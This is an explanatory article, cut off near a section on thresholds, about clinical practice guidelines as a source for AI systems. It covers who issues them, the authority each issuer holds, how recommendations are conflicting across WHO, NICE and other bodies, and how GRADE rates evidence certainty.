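# Clinical guidelines as a knowledge source for AI: who issues them, how evidence is graded, and what to do when they conflict

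## What a clinical guideline is and how it reaches an AI system

A clinical practice guideline is a document that recommends how to care for patients, such as which test to order, which drug to try first, and when to operate. International bodies, national agencies and specialist societies have published thousands of them. Doctors rely on them because no working doctor could read and weigh all the studies on even one common disease.

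Patients and doctors now also take medical questions to AI systems. Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program that has learned to write by training on a vast amount of text. Much of the treatment information they can provide comes from guidelines, directly or indirectly.

### Guidelines and the documents that resemble them

The usual definition of a clinical guideline comes from *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), a report by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body. Under this definition, a guideline's recommendations must rest on a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. In a systematic review, researchers fix the question and method in advance, then search for the relevant studies, judge their quality and summarise them. This makes it harder for the researchers to pick only the trials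 that suit them. The Institute's 1990 definition had asked only for "systematically developed statements", and people had come to use "guideline" for consensus statements, practice bulletins and plain expert advice.

The 2011 definition concerns how a guideline is developed and does not require good evidence, which does not exist for many conditions. A panel that searches properly and finds little can still write a trustworthy guideline if it explains its reasoning.

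An expert consensus statement can look much like a clinical guideline, but it records recommendations that a panel of specialists agreed on, often without a systematic review. The same websites carry both kinds of document. For *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) collected 6,115 documents from health departments, hospitals, medical societies and guideline platforms. They used a language model to filter out consensus statements, position papers and other weaker material, which removed more than a fifth of the documents and left 4,792.

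A drug label (in Britain, the "summary of product characteristics") gives the licensed uses, doses, contraindications and warnings for a single medicine. The manufacturer writes it and a regulator approves it. It seldom helps a doctor choose between that medicine and the alternatives. Guidelines are meant to do that, but they leave much of the safety detail to the label. For example, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE, 2026), which advises the health service in England, refers readers of its summary on obesity and diabetes drugs to the labels and other drug references for contraindications and monitoring. An AI system with guidelines but no labels would therefore lack some of the information a prescriber needs.

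A hospital protocol turns general advice into instructions for that hospital's staff, such as which of the drugs in its pharmacy to give, at what dose, and whom to call if the patient gets worse. It may follow a national guideline closely or depart from it for local reasons.

While seeing patients, doctors also consult summaries called point-of-care references, such as BMJ Best Practice and UpToDate. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* that these references are in demand because guidelines are long and can go out of date between revisions, whereas editors update the references continuously. BMJ Best Practice combines guidelines from several issuing bodies, adds expert opinion where evidence is scarce, and has separate US and international editions on some topics. The combined summary is convenient,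 but it is the editors' synthesis, and readers may have to search to find which body made which recommendation.

### How a panel makes a recommendation

The World Health Organization (WHO, 2025) documented each step of its first guideline on drugs for obesity, which makes it a good worked example. The guideline covers liraglutide, semaglutide and tirzepatide, three GLP-1 therapies that imitate a gut hormone and reduce appetite.

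WHO started with the panel. In August 2024 it published the names of the proposed members and invited objections. It barred shareholders and board members of the companies that make the drugs, and it dropped one candidate over a conflict of interest. The chapters of the guideline manual from India's Department of Health Research (DHR, 2026) follow much the same order, covering the steering group, declarations of interest and the panel before the clinical questions.

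Those questions follow a pattern called PICO, for population, intervention, comparison and outcome. In WHO's main question, the population was adults with obesity, the intervention was one of the three drugs, and the comparisons included placebo. Panel members scored each candidate outcome from 1 to 9, and a mean of 7 or more made it "critical". Weight, quality of life, adverse events, major cardiovascular events and death all qualified. The critical outcomes determine the overall certainty the panel assigns to the evidence. Users can also search recommendations by the four PICO parts in BIGG-REC, a database described on WHO's *Guidelines Review Committee* page.

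Next, an outside team carried out a systematic review of randomised trials for each drug and rated the certainty of the evidence for each outcome. The panel met in April and June 2025 to turn the results into recommendations. It worked through evidence-to-decision factors, including benefit, harm, patients' values, cost, equity and feasibility. At least 13 of the 18 members had to attend. Before looking at any evidence, they agreed that a 60% majority would be enough if consensus failed, but they reached consensus on the strength of the recommendations and the certainty of the evidence.

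External reviewers then commented on the draft but could not change the recommendations. A public consultation drew 290 readers and 16 full responses. WHO published the guideline on 1 December 2025, about fifteen months after the panel's first meeting.

Guidelines should be updated after publication. WHO calls its document a "living guideline" and intends to update it regularly, but Lin, Di and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, put the typical update cycle elsewhere at more than two years. They built an AI system to speed up the process, and their results show how much of the work is judgement. The system's ratings of certainty matched NICE's in 86% of cases when experts supervised it, but in only 69% when the researchers removed both the experts and the checking programs.

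Issuing bodies also make smaller changes between editions. NICE altered its tirzepatide guidance three times between June and September 2025, and the last of these changed the recommendation itself. Such changes make a guideline's date ambiguous. The cover of NICE's *Overweight and obesity management* (2025) gives a publication date of 14 January 2025 and an update date almost a year later.

### One recommendation and its fields

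WHO's main recommendation on these drugs is a single sentence, but a reader needs at least six pieces of information to use it properly.

| Field | Entry | Where a reader finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | World Health Organization | Title and page footers |
| Date | 1 December 2025 | Year on the copyright page, day in the press release |
| Population | Adults with a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more | The sentence itself gives "adults living with obesity"; the number is in the remarks |
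| Action | GLP-1 therapies "may be used as long-term treatment" | The sentence |
| Strength | Conditional | Heading above the sentence |
| Certainty | Moderate | Heading above the sentence |

BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The WHO (2025) press release also excludes pregnant women from the population, but neither the sentence nor the remarks beneath it mention them.

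Readers often confuse the strength of a recommendation with the certainty of the evidence. Certainty is the panel's confidence that the estimated effect is close to the true one, while strength is how firmly the panel advises the action. Here the panel had moderate confidence in the evidence but gave only a conditional recommendation. WHO's reasons were limited data on long-term use and on stopping treatment, the current price, unprepared health systems and the risk of widening inequalities. "Conditional" therefore did not mean that the drug probably doesn't work.

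These fields are easily separated, even by the issuer. One day after the guideline came out, WHO published a question-and-answer page, *Obesity* (2025), that states the population and action correctly but doesn't mention strength or certainty. A web search is likely to turn up plain-language pages like this one.

### Three routes into a language model

Guidelines reach a language model through its training text, through a search when a user asks a question, or as a document placed in the prompt. A single product may use all three.

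In training, developers feed the model an enormous collection of text and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts that text well. The collection includes guidelines, along with news stories about them, textbook summaries and superseded editions. The model ends up with a blend of these sources rather than separate copies, so a guideline's issuer and date are the details most likely to be lost. Tan and colleagues tested eight models on conversations in which a simulated doctor applied a guideline. The models identified the recommendation in 71% to 90% of cases but gave the guideline's correct title in only 4% to 30%. These models came out between April 2024 and August 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

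An outdated guideline is harder to spot than a missing title. Tan and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o's answers sometimes matched guidelines published after its release. One reason was that new editions repeat old advice, such as a yearly flu vaccine for nearly everyone over six months of age. A model with old knowledge therefore looks current until a recommendation changes.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) avoids some of this by having the system look things up. The developer collects documents, splits them into passages and indexes them for search. For each question, a search program finds the passages that match best and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. Staff can replace an old guideline without retraining the model, and the answer can cite its source. A chatbot that searches the web before answering works in much the same way, with the web as its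 collection.

RAG tends to lose information outside the retrieved passage. In the WHO guideline, the footer on each page gives the title and issuer but no date. The strength of the recommendation and the certainty of the evidence are in a heading, and the remark that excludes people with a BMI between 27 and 30 is the fourth bullet point below the recommendation. Splitting the text in the wrong place leaves "may be used as long-term treatment" with no grade and no lower BMI limit.

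The search can also miss relevant guidance. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that their system had more trouble locating the right guidance when a patient's symptoms did not yet point to a particular disease. Even with a clear diagnosis, one issuing body's advice may be spread across several documents. NICE acknowledges that its guidance on GLP-1 drugs is spread over various guidelines and drug appraisals, which can make it hard to find everything relevant to one person.

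A model can misreport a guideline even when the full document is in its prompt. Supplying the document this way still seems the safest route, because the model can read every field (assuming somebody supplied the current edition). Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models an old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98% of cases but carried it over in full in only 78%. Common errors by a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, included missing qualifiers, the wrong strength or certainty, and the wrong population. Another AI model graded the answers, but two clinicians who checked 300 of the small model's answers found the same kind of gap between recognising a change and carrying it over in full.

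Giving an AI system as much text as possible does not help. In Bergamaschi and colleagues' tests of Google's Gemini models, condensed excerpts from BMJ Best Practice consistently produced better answers than the full entries. A person or a program therefore has to decide what goes into the excerpt.

### One patient, two recommendations

Suppose a 45-year-old woman in Leeds with a BMI of 33 and high blood pressure asks an AI system whether tirzepatide is recommended for her. The WHO guideline conditionally recommends it as an option, but NICE's guidance does not, because it requires a BMI of at least 35 and at least one weight-related illness. The manufacturer had proposed a BMI of 30 with one such illness. NICE accepted that the trials point to a benefit, but the likely cost for that wider group was above what it considers an acceptable use of NHS money.

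NICE usually lowers the threshold by 2.5 points for people of South Asian and several other ethnic backgrounds, so this woman would meet it if her family came from Pakistan. She would still have to wait, because the health service is phasing the drug in and the stages announced up to March 2027 require at least three weight-related conditions. She might instead qualify for semaglutide through a specialist service, but NICE limits that treatment to two years, whereas WHO recommends long-term treatment.

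A system that retrieves only one of these documents will give her a confident answer that may be wrong. If it retrieves both, it must decide which applies in Leeds, whether she is asking if the drug would help her or if the health service will pay for it, whether to ask about her ethnic background, and whether to tell her that WHO and NICE differ.

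## Who issues guidelines and what authority each body has

The WHO and NICE documents that disagree about the woman in Leeds differ in authority as well as in their BMI limits. A doctor might reasonably call both bodies authoritative, but nobody in England has to act on a WHO recommendation. The health service does have to pay for a drug once NICE recommends it in a type of document called a technology appraisal.

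A guideline can have authority in at least four senses. It has legal force if the law requires somebody to follow it or attaches a consequence to departing from it. This often applies to an insurer or a hospital, and the doctor may remain free to do otherwise. It affects payment if an insurer or health service pays for care, or refuses to, because of its recommendations. Its method is sound if the panel searched the evidence properly, managed its members' conflicts of interest and explained its judgements. The profession accepts it if doctors treat it as a description of good practice, whatever its legal status.

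The recommendation with legal force is not always the current one. In November 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and other preventive care, stopped recommending routine mammograms for women in their forties. Congress was then writing the Affordable Care Act, which makes insurers cover what the Task Force recommends, and it added a clause to disregard the 2009 breast screening advice. The Task Force's 2002 recommendation therefore determined what insurers had to cover, even though the 2009 one was based on a newer evidence review. The Task Force did not return to recommending routine screening from age 40 until 2024, when it advised a mammogram every other year from 40 to 74, as USPSTF's *Final Recommendation Statement* explains.

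### The World Health Organization

WHO picks a new panel for each guideline. The panel that wrote its advice on obesity drugs had 18 members. Some of WHO's money comes from member states' dues, but more comes from voluntary contributions by governments and foundations. Its guidelines are meant for health ministries and the people who run health programmes as well as doctors.

WHO's constitution lets its assembly of member states adopt regulations, which bind every country that does not opt out, and formal, non-binding recommendations. WHO's staff publish clinical guidelines separately, as technical advice, and a country that ignores them faces no penalty.

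A WHO guideline can affect payment where a country depends on outside funding. The Global Fund, which pays for much of the HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment in poorer countries, consults WHO and national treatment guidelines when it decides which medicines its grants may buy. In countries that rely on these grants, a WHO guideline can therefore work almost as a purchasing rule, while elsewhere it may be only background reading.

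### NICE in England and the G-BA in Germany

NICE gets most of its money from the government and charges companies to appraise their products. Its committees include doctors, economists and lay members, none of whom are NICE employees. They produce two kinds of advice with very different legal consequences.

A technology appraisal covers one treatment or a small group of them, usually new drugs. Under regulation 7 of the 2013 regulations that govern NICE, the local bodies that buy care for the health service must fund a treatment that an appraisal recommends, normally within three months. Doctors do not have to prescribe it. NICE can extend the deadline, and it gave the health service up to 12 years to reach everyone eligible for tirzepatide because so many people would qualify.

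A NICE guideline covers the care of a whole condition. NICE tells professionals to take its guidelines fully into account but says that applying them is not mandatory. The health service still cannot simply ignore them. In 2014 the High Court considered a local health service buyer's refusal to pay for egg freezing before a woman's chemotherapy, contrary to a NICE guideline. The judge held that the buyer could not reject the guideline simply because it disagreed with NICE about the science. A buyer may depart from a guideline if it has a better reason.

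NICE publishes both kinds of document on the same website under the same logo. An AI system that treats them alike may tell a patient that she has a right to something NICE only suggests, or that NICE only suggests something she has a right to.

Germany gives the two jobs to separate organisations. The Federal Joint Committee, or G-BA, decides what statutory health insurance, which covers about nine in ten Germans, will pay for. Of its 13 voting members, five come from insurers, five come from hospitals, doctors and dentists, and three are impartial. Patients' representatives may speak and propose motions but cannot vote. A levy on each course of treatment funds the committee. Its directives bind insurers, doctors and patients in the statutory scheme, although the health ministry can object to a directive on legal grounds before it takes effect.

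In Germany, specialist medical societies issue the clinical guidelines. Their umbrella organisation, AWMF, keeps the national register and classifies each guideline by how its panel worked. AWMF states that the guidelines do not legally bind doctors. The societies pay for many of them, and the charity German Cancer Aid supports those on cancer.

Obesity drugs show how far a German guideline and a G-BA directive can differ. German law bars statutory insurers from paying for drugs whose main purpose is weight loss, and in March 2024 the G-BA put Wegovy, the brand of semaglutide sold for that purpose, on its list of excluded medicines. Later that year, the updated obesity guideline in AWMF's register included such drugs among the treatment options. Both documents were correct, because the guideline covers which treatments to consider and the directive covers what statutory insurers pay for.

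### The US Preventive Services Task Force

The Task Force consists of 16 volunteers who assess screening tests, counselling and preventive drugs for people without symptoms. A federal agency, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), provides its staff and pays for its evidence reviews. Its advice is meant for primary care doctors, who don't have to follow it. However, since 2010 most insurers have had to cover any service with one of the Task Force's top two grades, A or B, at no cost to the patient.

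This power over insurers led to a lawsuit by Texas employers who objected to covering HIV-prevention drugs. They argued that people with so much power had to be nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. According to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.*, two lower courts agreed. The second, the Fifth Circuit, reasoned that members could not be independent and free from political pressure, as the law requires, if they also answered to the health secretary.

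The Supreme Court disagreed in June 2025, by six votes to three. It held that the secretary properly appoints the members, and supervises and directs them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court's Appointments Clause Ruling Preserves ACA Preventive-Services Coverage Requirements* (2025). The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc* (2025) gives two main grounds for the ruling: the secretary can dismiss members at will and can review their recommendations before they take effect. The ruling preserved free preventive care for insured Americans and confirmed that the secretary controls who decides what that care includes.

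USPSTF's *Breast Cancer* (2024) begins with a notice that the Task Force's recommendations "are independent of the U.S. government", meaning that they are not the health department's official position. That was a fair description at the time, but an AI system that quoted it now to explain how the Task Force works would mislead people.

The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has since used these powers. In May 2026 he removed two of the panel's leaders. Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health committee* (2026) describes them as the chair and vice chair, while Gleeson's *Kennedy appoints 8 new US Preventive Services Task Force members* (2026) describes them as two vice chairs. In September he appointed eight new members, half of the panel. From Reuters' descriptions, only a paediatrician and a family doctor clearly come from primary care. The others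 include two heart specialists, a radiologist and an expert in health finance. The president of the American Medical Association called the appointments a significant departure from the panel's traditional membership.

The USPSTF met on 19 and 20 November 2026 to take up recommendations for the first time since March 2025. The fullest account is AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026), a commentary from an association of health services researchers, who have a stake in such evidence reviews. It is fairly positive about the members. They considered three drafts by the previous panel, heard an independent evidence review on lifestyle counselling, and kept asking whether each service does more good than harm in healthy people.

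AcademyHealth is much less happy with the decisions made around them. Some panel members told the *Washington Post* that health department officials had edited the cervical cancer recommendation, including by removing references to race and ethnicity. When members raised the idea of another round of public comment, the answer was that the edits were merely editorial. The agency also invited three experts to argue for wider screening without an accompanying systematic review. All three disclosed advisory ties to drug companies. All 16 members now serve under conflict-of-interest waivers, whereas the department used to ask candidates to sell conflicting investments. The agency's director said members' financial conflicts would stay confidential.

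The meaning of a grade could also change. The Task Force has long kept cost out of its grades because an A or B triggers coverage, but the November meeting produced a working group on cost-effectiveness. If cost did enter the grades, a low one might mean "too expensive" instead of "too little benefit", an ambiguity readers already face with NICE. Earlier panels' grades remain in force until the Task Force replaces them. A grade from 2024 and one from 2027 will bind insurers equally, so the date will be the main clue to how the panel reached each grade.

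### Drug regulators

Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) employ scientists to judge whether a medicine is safe and effective enough to sell. Industry fees supply nearly half of the FDA's budget. A manufacturer may market a drug only for the uses on its label, but doctors in the United States and Britain may prescribe it for other uses. China's Physicians Law, in force since March 2022, allows this only in special circumstances, such as the lack of a better treatment, and requires medical evidence and the patient's clear consent.

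A licence also doesn't oblige anyone to pay for a drug. Britain's regulator licensed tirzepatide for weight management in adults with a BMI of 30 or more, so a private doctor may lawfully prescribe it to the woman in Leeds at her own expense. She could therefore get three correct answers to her question: WHO conditionally recommends the drug for people like her, the regulator permits it, and NICE declines to fund it.

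### Specialty societies and expert panels

Specialist societies, such as those for cardiologists and oncologists, write guidelines for their members. Most people on the panels practise the specialty, which gives them detailed knowledge and sometimes a stake in its procedures. Funding comes from dues, journals and conferences, and in some societies from companies. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association pay for their joint guidelines themselves and accept no commercial support for them.

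Doctors face no formal penalty for ignoring guidelines from professional bodies, but these are often the guidelines that specialists know best and follow most closely. That acceptance can affect what insurers pay for. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, covers unlicensed uses of cancer drugs if one of several officially recognised reference works supports them. In 2008 the government added the reference work published by the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of cancer centres. Experts at those centres now influence what Medicare pays for, although no statute names them. A professional society may also contradict its own government, as the American Academy of Pediatrics does with its childhood vaccine schedule.

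An expert panel that writes a consensus statement may have no permanent organisation behind it. A few specialists, a journal or a company with a product in the field can convene one, and the organiser usually chooses the members and arranges the funding. The statement is written for colleagues and has no legal force of its own. Its influence depends mostly on its signatories' reputations, and can be considerable for a rare disease with no other guidance.

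### National and provincial documents in China

China gives some clinical documents an unusually clear legal effect. A patient who sues a hospital normally has to prove that it was at fault. Under Article 1222 of the Civil Code, in force since 2021, the court presumes the hospital was at fault if it broke a law, a regulation or another provision on "diagnosis and treatment norms". The patient still has to show harm and its cause. The presumption applies regardless of how strong the evidence behind the norm is.

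The Code does not define "norms". The safest examples are documents from the National Health Commission, the country's health ministry, which convenes experts to write them. The Commission calls some norms, some plans and some guidelines, such as its 2024 guideline on obesity (which sets the threshold for obesity at a BMI of 28, against WHO's 30). The Chinese Medical Association, the main professional society, publishes guidelines through its specialist branches under the same Chinese word, *zhinan*, so a model that has only the title cannot tell a Commission guideline from an Association one. The Commission's documents normally come with an official document number, which the Association's lack.

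Breaching the Association's guidelines can also have legal consequences, though it would be too strong to say that it triggers the presumption. The Physicians Law requires doctors to follow clinical guidelines but does not specify whose. Courts and the experts who advise them may also consult society guidelines and consensus statements when judging whether care met the standard of its time.

In China, a "provincial guideline" can come from either a provincial health commission or a provincial medical association. The commission is part of the government, and hospitals in the province answer to it. The association is a professional society, and its documents, many of them consensus statements, have no official force of their own. A system that stores documents from both as "provincial" loses this difference in authority.

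Provincial authorities often adapt a national document with the issuing body's approval. In its COVID-19 treatment plan, the Commission told regions to adjust the plan's traditional Chinese medicine prescriptions to the local climate and patients' constitutions, and a number of provinces issued their own versions. The Supreme People's Court has also told judges they may consider the local level of medical care when assessing fault.

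Some provincial documents go beyond the national position. The Guangdong Pharmaceutical Association publishes a list of medicine uses that the nationally approved labels omit, with supporting evidence. The list has no legal force, but pharmacists well outside Guangdong consult it, and the Physicians Law's condition about evidence gives them a reason to. Ranking every provincial document below every national one would make this list hard to find.

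Provinces have little say over which drugs the public insurance covers. In 2019 the national insurance administration ended their power to add ordinary medicines to the reimbursement list and gave them three years to remove earlier additions. They may still add certain items, such as ethnic medicines and preparations that hospitals make themselves.

### National and provincial bodies in Canada

Canada's provinces control payment for health care, a power that China's provinces have lost. Each province runs its own health insurance and screening programmes, so national guidelines on these matters are only advice, both to provincial governments and to doctors.

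Several provinces also write clinical guidelines. In British Columbia, the health ministry and the doctors' association run a joint committee that writes them for family doctors. Ontario's cancer agency bases its guidelines on systematic reviews. In 2016 the American Society of Clinical Oncology endorsed the Ontario guideline on monitoring early prostate cancer instead of treating it immediately. This endorsement by a national society in a much larger country is another reason not to assume that provincial guidelines are weaker.

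The federal government set up the national body, the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care, in 2009. Its *Recommendations on screening for breast cancer in women 40-74 years of age* (2018) advised against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49, and its draft *Breast Cancer (Update)* (2024) kept this position. The Canadian Cancer Society and others wanted screening from 40, and the government suspended the Task Force in March 2025 (Ritchie, 2026, *Canada launches new preventive health advisory committee after disbanding task force*).

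The final report of an external review of the Task Force came out in June 2025. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Draft Implementation Plan for the Renewed Canadian Task Force* set April 2026 as the target for a relaunch. The National Advisory Committee on Preventive Health Services replaced the Task Force in June 2026, according to the agency's *New National Advisory Committee to support preventive health care in Canada* (2026). It had not yet announced which topics it would take up. Its rules, published in the Government of Canada's *National Advisory Committee on Preventive Health Services*, require a majority from primary care but allow medical specialists to be full members. The Task Force had let its four breast cancer specialists advise on the 2024 draft but not vote on the direction of the recommendations.

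The Task Force's website lists the 2011 and 2018 breast screening guidelines as "no longer current" and directs readers to the 2024 draft. According to the draft, a final version will follow, but the body that was to write it no longer exists. An AI system asked for Canada's national guideline on mammograms at 42 should therefore answer that there is no current final one. But a search program looking for the newest official document will return the draft, and one that filters out drafts will return the 2018 guideline.

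The provinces have moved ahead in the meantime. CKOM's *Saskatchewan drops maximum age for screening mammograms from 43 to 40* (2026) reports that Saskatchewan lowered its starting age in July 2026, which made about 76,000 women eligible by the government's figures. Manitoba lowered its starting age from 50 to 45 in January 2026. ChrisD.ca's *Manitoba Lowers Breast Cancer Screening Age to 40* (2026) reports that women there will be able to book their own screening from age 40 as of 31 December. A 42-year-old in Winnipeg therefore could not yet book her own screening in early December, although someone reading the headlines might have thought she could.

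The provinces disagree with the national advice less than they appear to. The 2024 draft suggests not screening women in their forties systematically, but says that those who want a mammogram after learning about the benefits and harms should be offered one every two to three years. Letting women book their own mammograms at 40 is largely compatible with this, provided that they get the information first. Sending every woman an invitation letter at 40, which advocacy groups are now asking Manitoba to do, would depart from the draft's advice.

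These announcements are also decisions about who may book a mammogram, and they include no rating of the evidence. The draft rated its evidence on women in their forties as very low certainty. Eligibility does not guarantee an appointment. In *Breast cancer screening age drops to 40* (Gerrard, 2026), a breast cancer survivor who welcomed Manitoba's decision doubted that the province had enough machines and staff to carry it out.

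The examples of China and Canada suggest a test for any provincial document. A document that keeps the national recommendation's population and action, and changes only how local services deliver the care, is an adaptation. One that changes who should get the care or what care they should get is a departure, and an AI system should report it as the province's own position.

### The issuers compared

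The table compares the main issuers on the four kinds of authority. The method column describes each body's usual procedure, but individual documents can be much better or worse.

| Issuer | Legal force | Effect on payment | Method | Acceptance by doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO guidelines | None | Indirect, through donors | Systematic review | Wide, especially where national guidelines are lacking |
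| NICE technology appraisals | Oblige the health service to fund | Direct | Evidence review and cost-effectiveness | Wide, with disputes over refusals |
| NICE guidelines | Health service must have good reason to depart | Indirect | Systematic review and cost-effectiveness | Wide |
| US Task Force | A and B grades bind most insurers | Direct | Independent evidence review; political edits alleged in 2026 | Long-standing in primary care, now less secure |
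| G-BA directives | Bind insurers, doctors and patients in the statutory scheme | Direct | Formal assessment of evidence | Doctors must comply in any case |
| Guidelines in AWMF's register | None | Indirect | Varies by class | Wide |
| Drug regulators | Bind manufacturers | A licence is usually necessary, never enough | Review of company trials | Wide, especially on safety |
| Specialty societies | None of their own | Sometimes, as with US cancer drugs | Varies | Often the widest within the specialty |
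| Expert panels | None of their own | Rare | Often no systematic review | Depends on the signatories |
| China's National Health Commission | Breach of a norm leads to presumed fault | Indirect | Varies | Wide |
| Chinese Medical Association | Unsettled | Indirect | Varies | Wide |
| Chinese provincial associations | None of their own | Little | Mostly consensus | Mostly local, with exceptions |
| Canada's national committee | None | None; provinces decide | Systematic review under the old Task Force | Divided over breast screening |
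| Canadian provincial bodies | Vary | Direct where they set eligibility | From systematic review to none | Mostly local, with exceptions |

Developers of AI systems usually combine all this into a single ranking. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts about 40,000 mostly Chinese documents into three tiers. The first holds international and national evidence-based guidelines and regulators' safety documents, the second holds peer-reviewed consensus statements, and the third holds textbooks and validated hospital procedures. The researchers say that this is not a validated grading system, and they store the tier separately from the certainty and strength that each document reports.

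Their scheme is sensible as a rough guide to method, but it barely reflects the other kinds of authority. A WHO guideline and a National Health Commission guideline can share the top tier, although only the second can lead a Chinese court to presume fault. The tier definitions omit provincial guidelines. The choice of library also matters for scoring, because Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have received no credit for relying on equivalent international guidance.

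Tan and colleagues discarded the consensus statements that the Chinese team kept. They drew 22% of their recommendations from Canada, more than from any other country, and relatively few from mainland China. A system built on their collection would give a doctor in Shandong advice mostly from bodies that have no authority there.

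## How evidence and recommendations are graded

An issuing body's authority determines who has to act on its advice, but it is a poor guide to how good the evidence is or how firmly the panel meant the advice. Most bodies therefore grade each recommendation, usually with a word, a letter or a number. They follow several schemes, some of which use similar symbols to mean quite different things.

The most widely used scheme is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Researchers began work on it in 2000, partly to reduce the confusion caused by many rival schemes. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now use or endorse it. WHO and NICE are among them. Reviewers first rate the certainty of the evidence, and a panel then decides how strongly to recommend for or against the treatment.

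### Rating the certainty of the evidence

Reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome separately, because the same trials can provide good evidence about weight loss and poor evidence about a rare side effect. Each final rating is high, moderate, low or very low.

Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, start at high certainty. Observational studies start at low, because people who happened to get a treatment may differ from those who didn't in ways that affect their health. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) starts both kinds at high, according to its *Assessing certainty of evidence*. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, also allow observational studies to start at high if reviewers use a particular tool for judging bias, but expect them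 to then take off two levels for the lack of randomisation. A sound observational study therefore normally ends at low whether it starts at high or low.

Reviewers then consider five reasons to lower the rating. Each usually costs one level, or two if the problem is very serious.

*Risk of bias* covers flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as patients knowing which treatment they were getting or many dropping out. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), part of a series on a simplified version of GRADE, advises lowering the rating if flawed studies dominate. If there are enough sound studies and their results clearly differ from those of the flawed ones, it advises using only the sound studies. In one review of steroids for pneumonia, the flawed trials suggested that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 4.4 days, and the sound ones suggested one day. The reviewers reported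 one day and did not lower the rating.

*Inconsistency* means that the studies' results differ widely and nobody can explain why. If reviewers can explain the difference, they have reason to split the question instead. For example, surgery to clear a neck artery helps people with symptoms and severe narrowing but appears to harm people with no symptoms and mild narrowing, so reviewers should rate the two groups separately.

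*Indirectness* means that the studies addressed a slightly different question from the panel's. The patients may differ from those the guideline covers, or the researchers may have measured blood pressure when the panel wanted to know about strokes.

*Imprecision* means that there were too few patients or events to pin down the effect.

*Publication bias* means that unfavourable studies probably never appeared in print. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues cite a study that checked 74 antidepressant trials against the US drug regulator's records. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and companies published 37 of those. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published as if they were positive.

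Reviewers can also raise a rating for three reasons, mainly for observational studies. One is a large effect. If a risk at least doubles or halves, reviewers may raise the rating one level, and a fivefold change may justify two. Babies who sleep on their fronts have about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death, which is enough for one level.

Another is a dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment produces more of the effect. This can mislead, as when several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer. Heavy smokers drank more coffee, and smoking was the cause.

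The remaining reason applies when the likely biases all work against the result. Large studies found higher death rates in for-profit hospitals, even though the other hospitals probably had sicker patients. The true difference is therefore likely larger than observed. Core GRADE omits this reason, so two teams that both report using GRADE may follow slightly different rules. The Working Group discourages modified versions for reasons like this.

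### A worked example

Antibiotics often give children diarrhoea, and some doctors prescribe probiotics (live bacteria or yeasts) alongside them to prevent it. Schünemann and colleagues base one of their sample tables on a review of whether this works.

For children over five, the reviewers found four trials with 624 participants. The risk ratio was 0.81, meaning diarrhoea was 19% less common with probiotics. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 0.53 to 1.21, or from a 47% reduction to a 21% increase.

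How much a 19% reduction matters depends on how common diarrhoea is, so GRADE users convert it into a number of cases. Without probiotics, 112 of every 1,000 children had diarrhoea. Multiplying 112 by 0.81 gives about 90, and doing the same with the ends of the interval gives 59 and 136. The best estimate is about 22 fewer cases per 1,000, with a range from 53 fewer to 24 more.

| Step | The reviewers' judgement | Level after the step |
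|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Randomised trials | High |
| Risk of bias | The trials lost track of many children: down one | Moderate |
| Inconsistency | No deduction | Moderate |
| Indirectness | No deduction | Moderate |
| Imprecision | Few events, and the range includes appreciable benefit and harm: down one | Low |
| Publication bias | No deduction | Low |

The result for children under five was much clearer. In seven trials with 1,474 participants, probiotics cut the number of cases from 223 to about 90 per 1,000, and the smallest reduction in the estimated range was 101 per 1,000. The reviewers lowered the evidence rating by one level, to moderate, because some children were lost to follow-up, but did not lower it for imprecision.

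GRADE has standard wording for each level of certainty. In the *Core GRADE 2* version (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a treatment "improves" an outcome if the evidence is high certainty, "likely" improves it if moderate and "may" improve it if low. At very low certainty, reviewers write that they are very uncertain about the effect. Probiotics therefore likely prevent diarrhoea in younger children (moderate certainty) and may prevent it in older ones (low certainty). These words are easy to mistake for ordinary academic caution, but a chatbot that changes "may reduce" to "reduces" overstates the certainty of the evidence by two levels, from low to high.

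### The choice of threshold

Many panels still explain certainty as confidence that the estimate is close to the truth. The Working Group now defines it more specifically, as certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. Someone has to choose the threshold, and that choice can change the grade.

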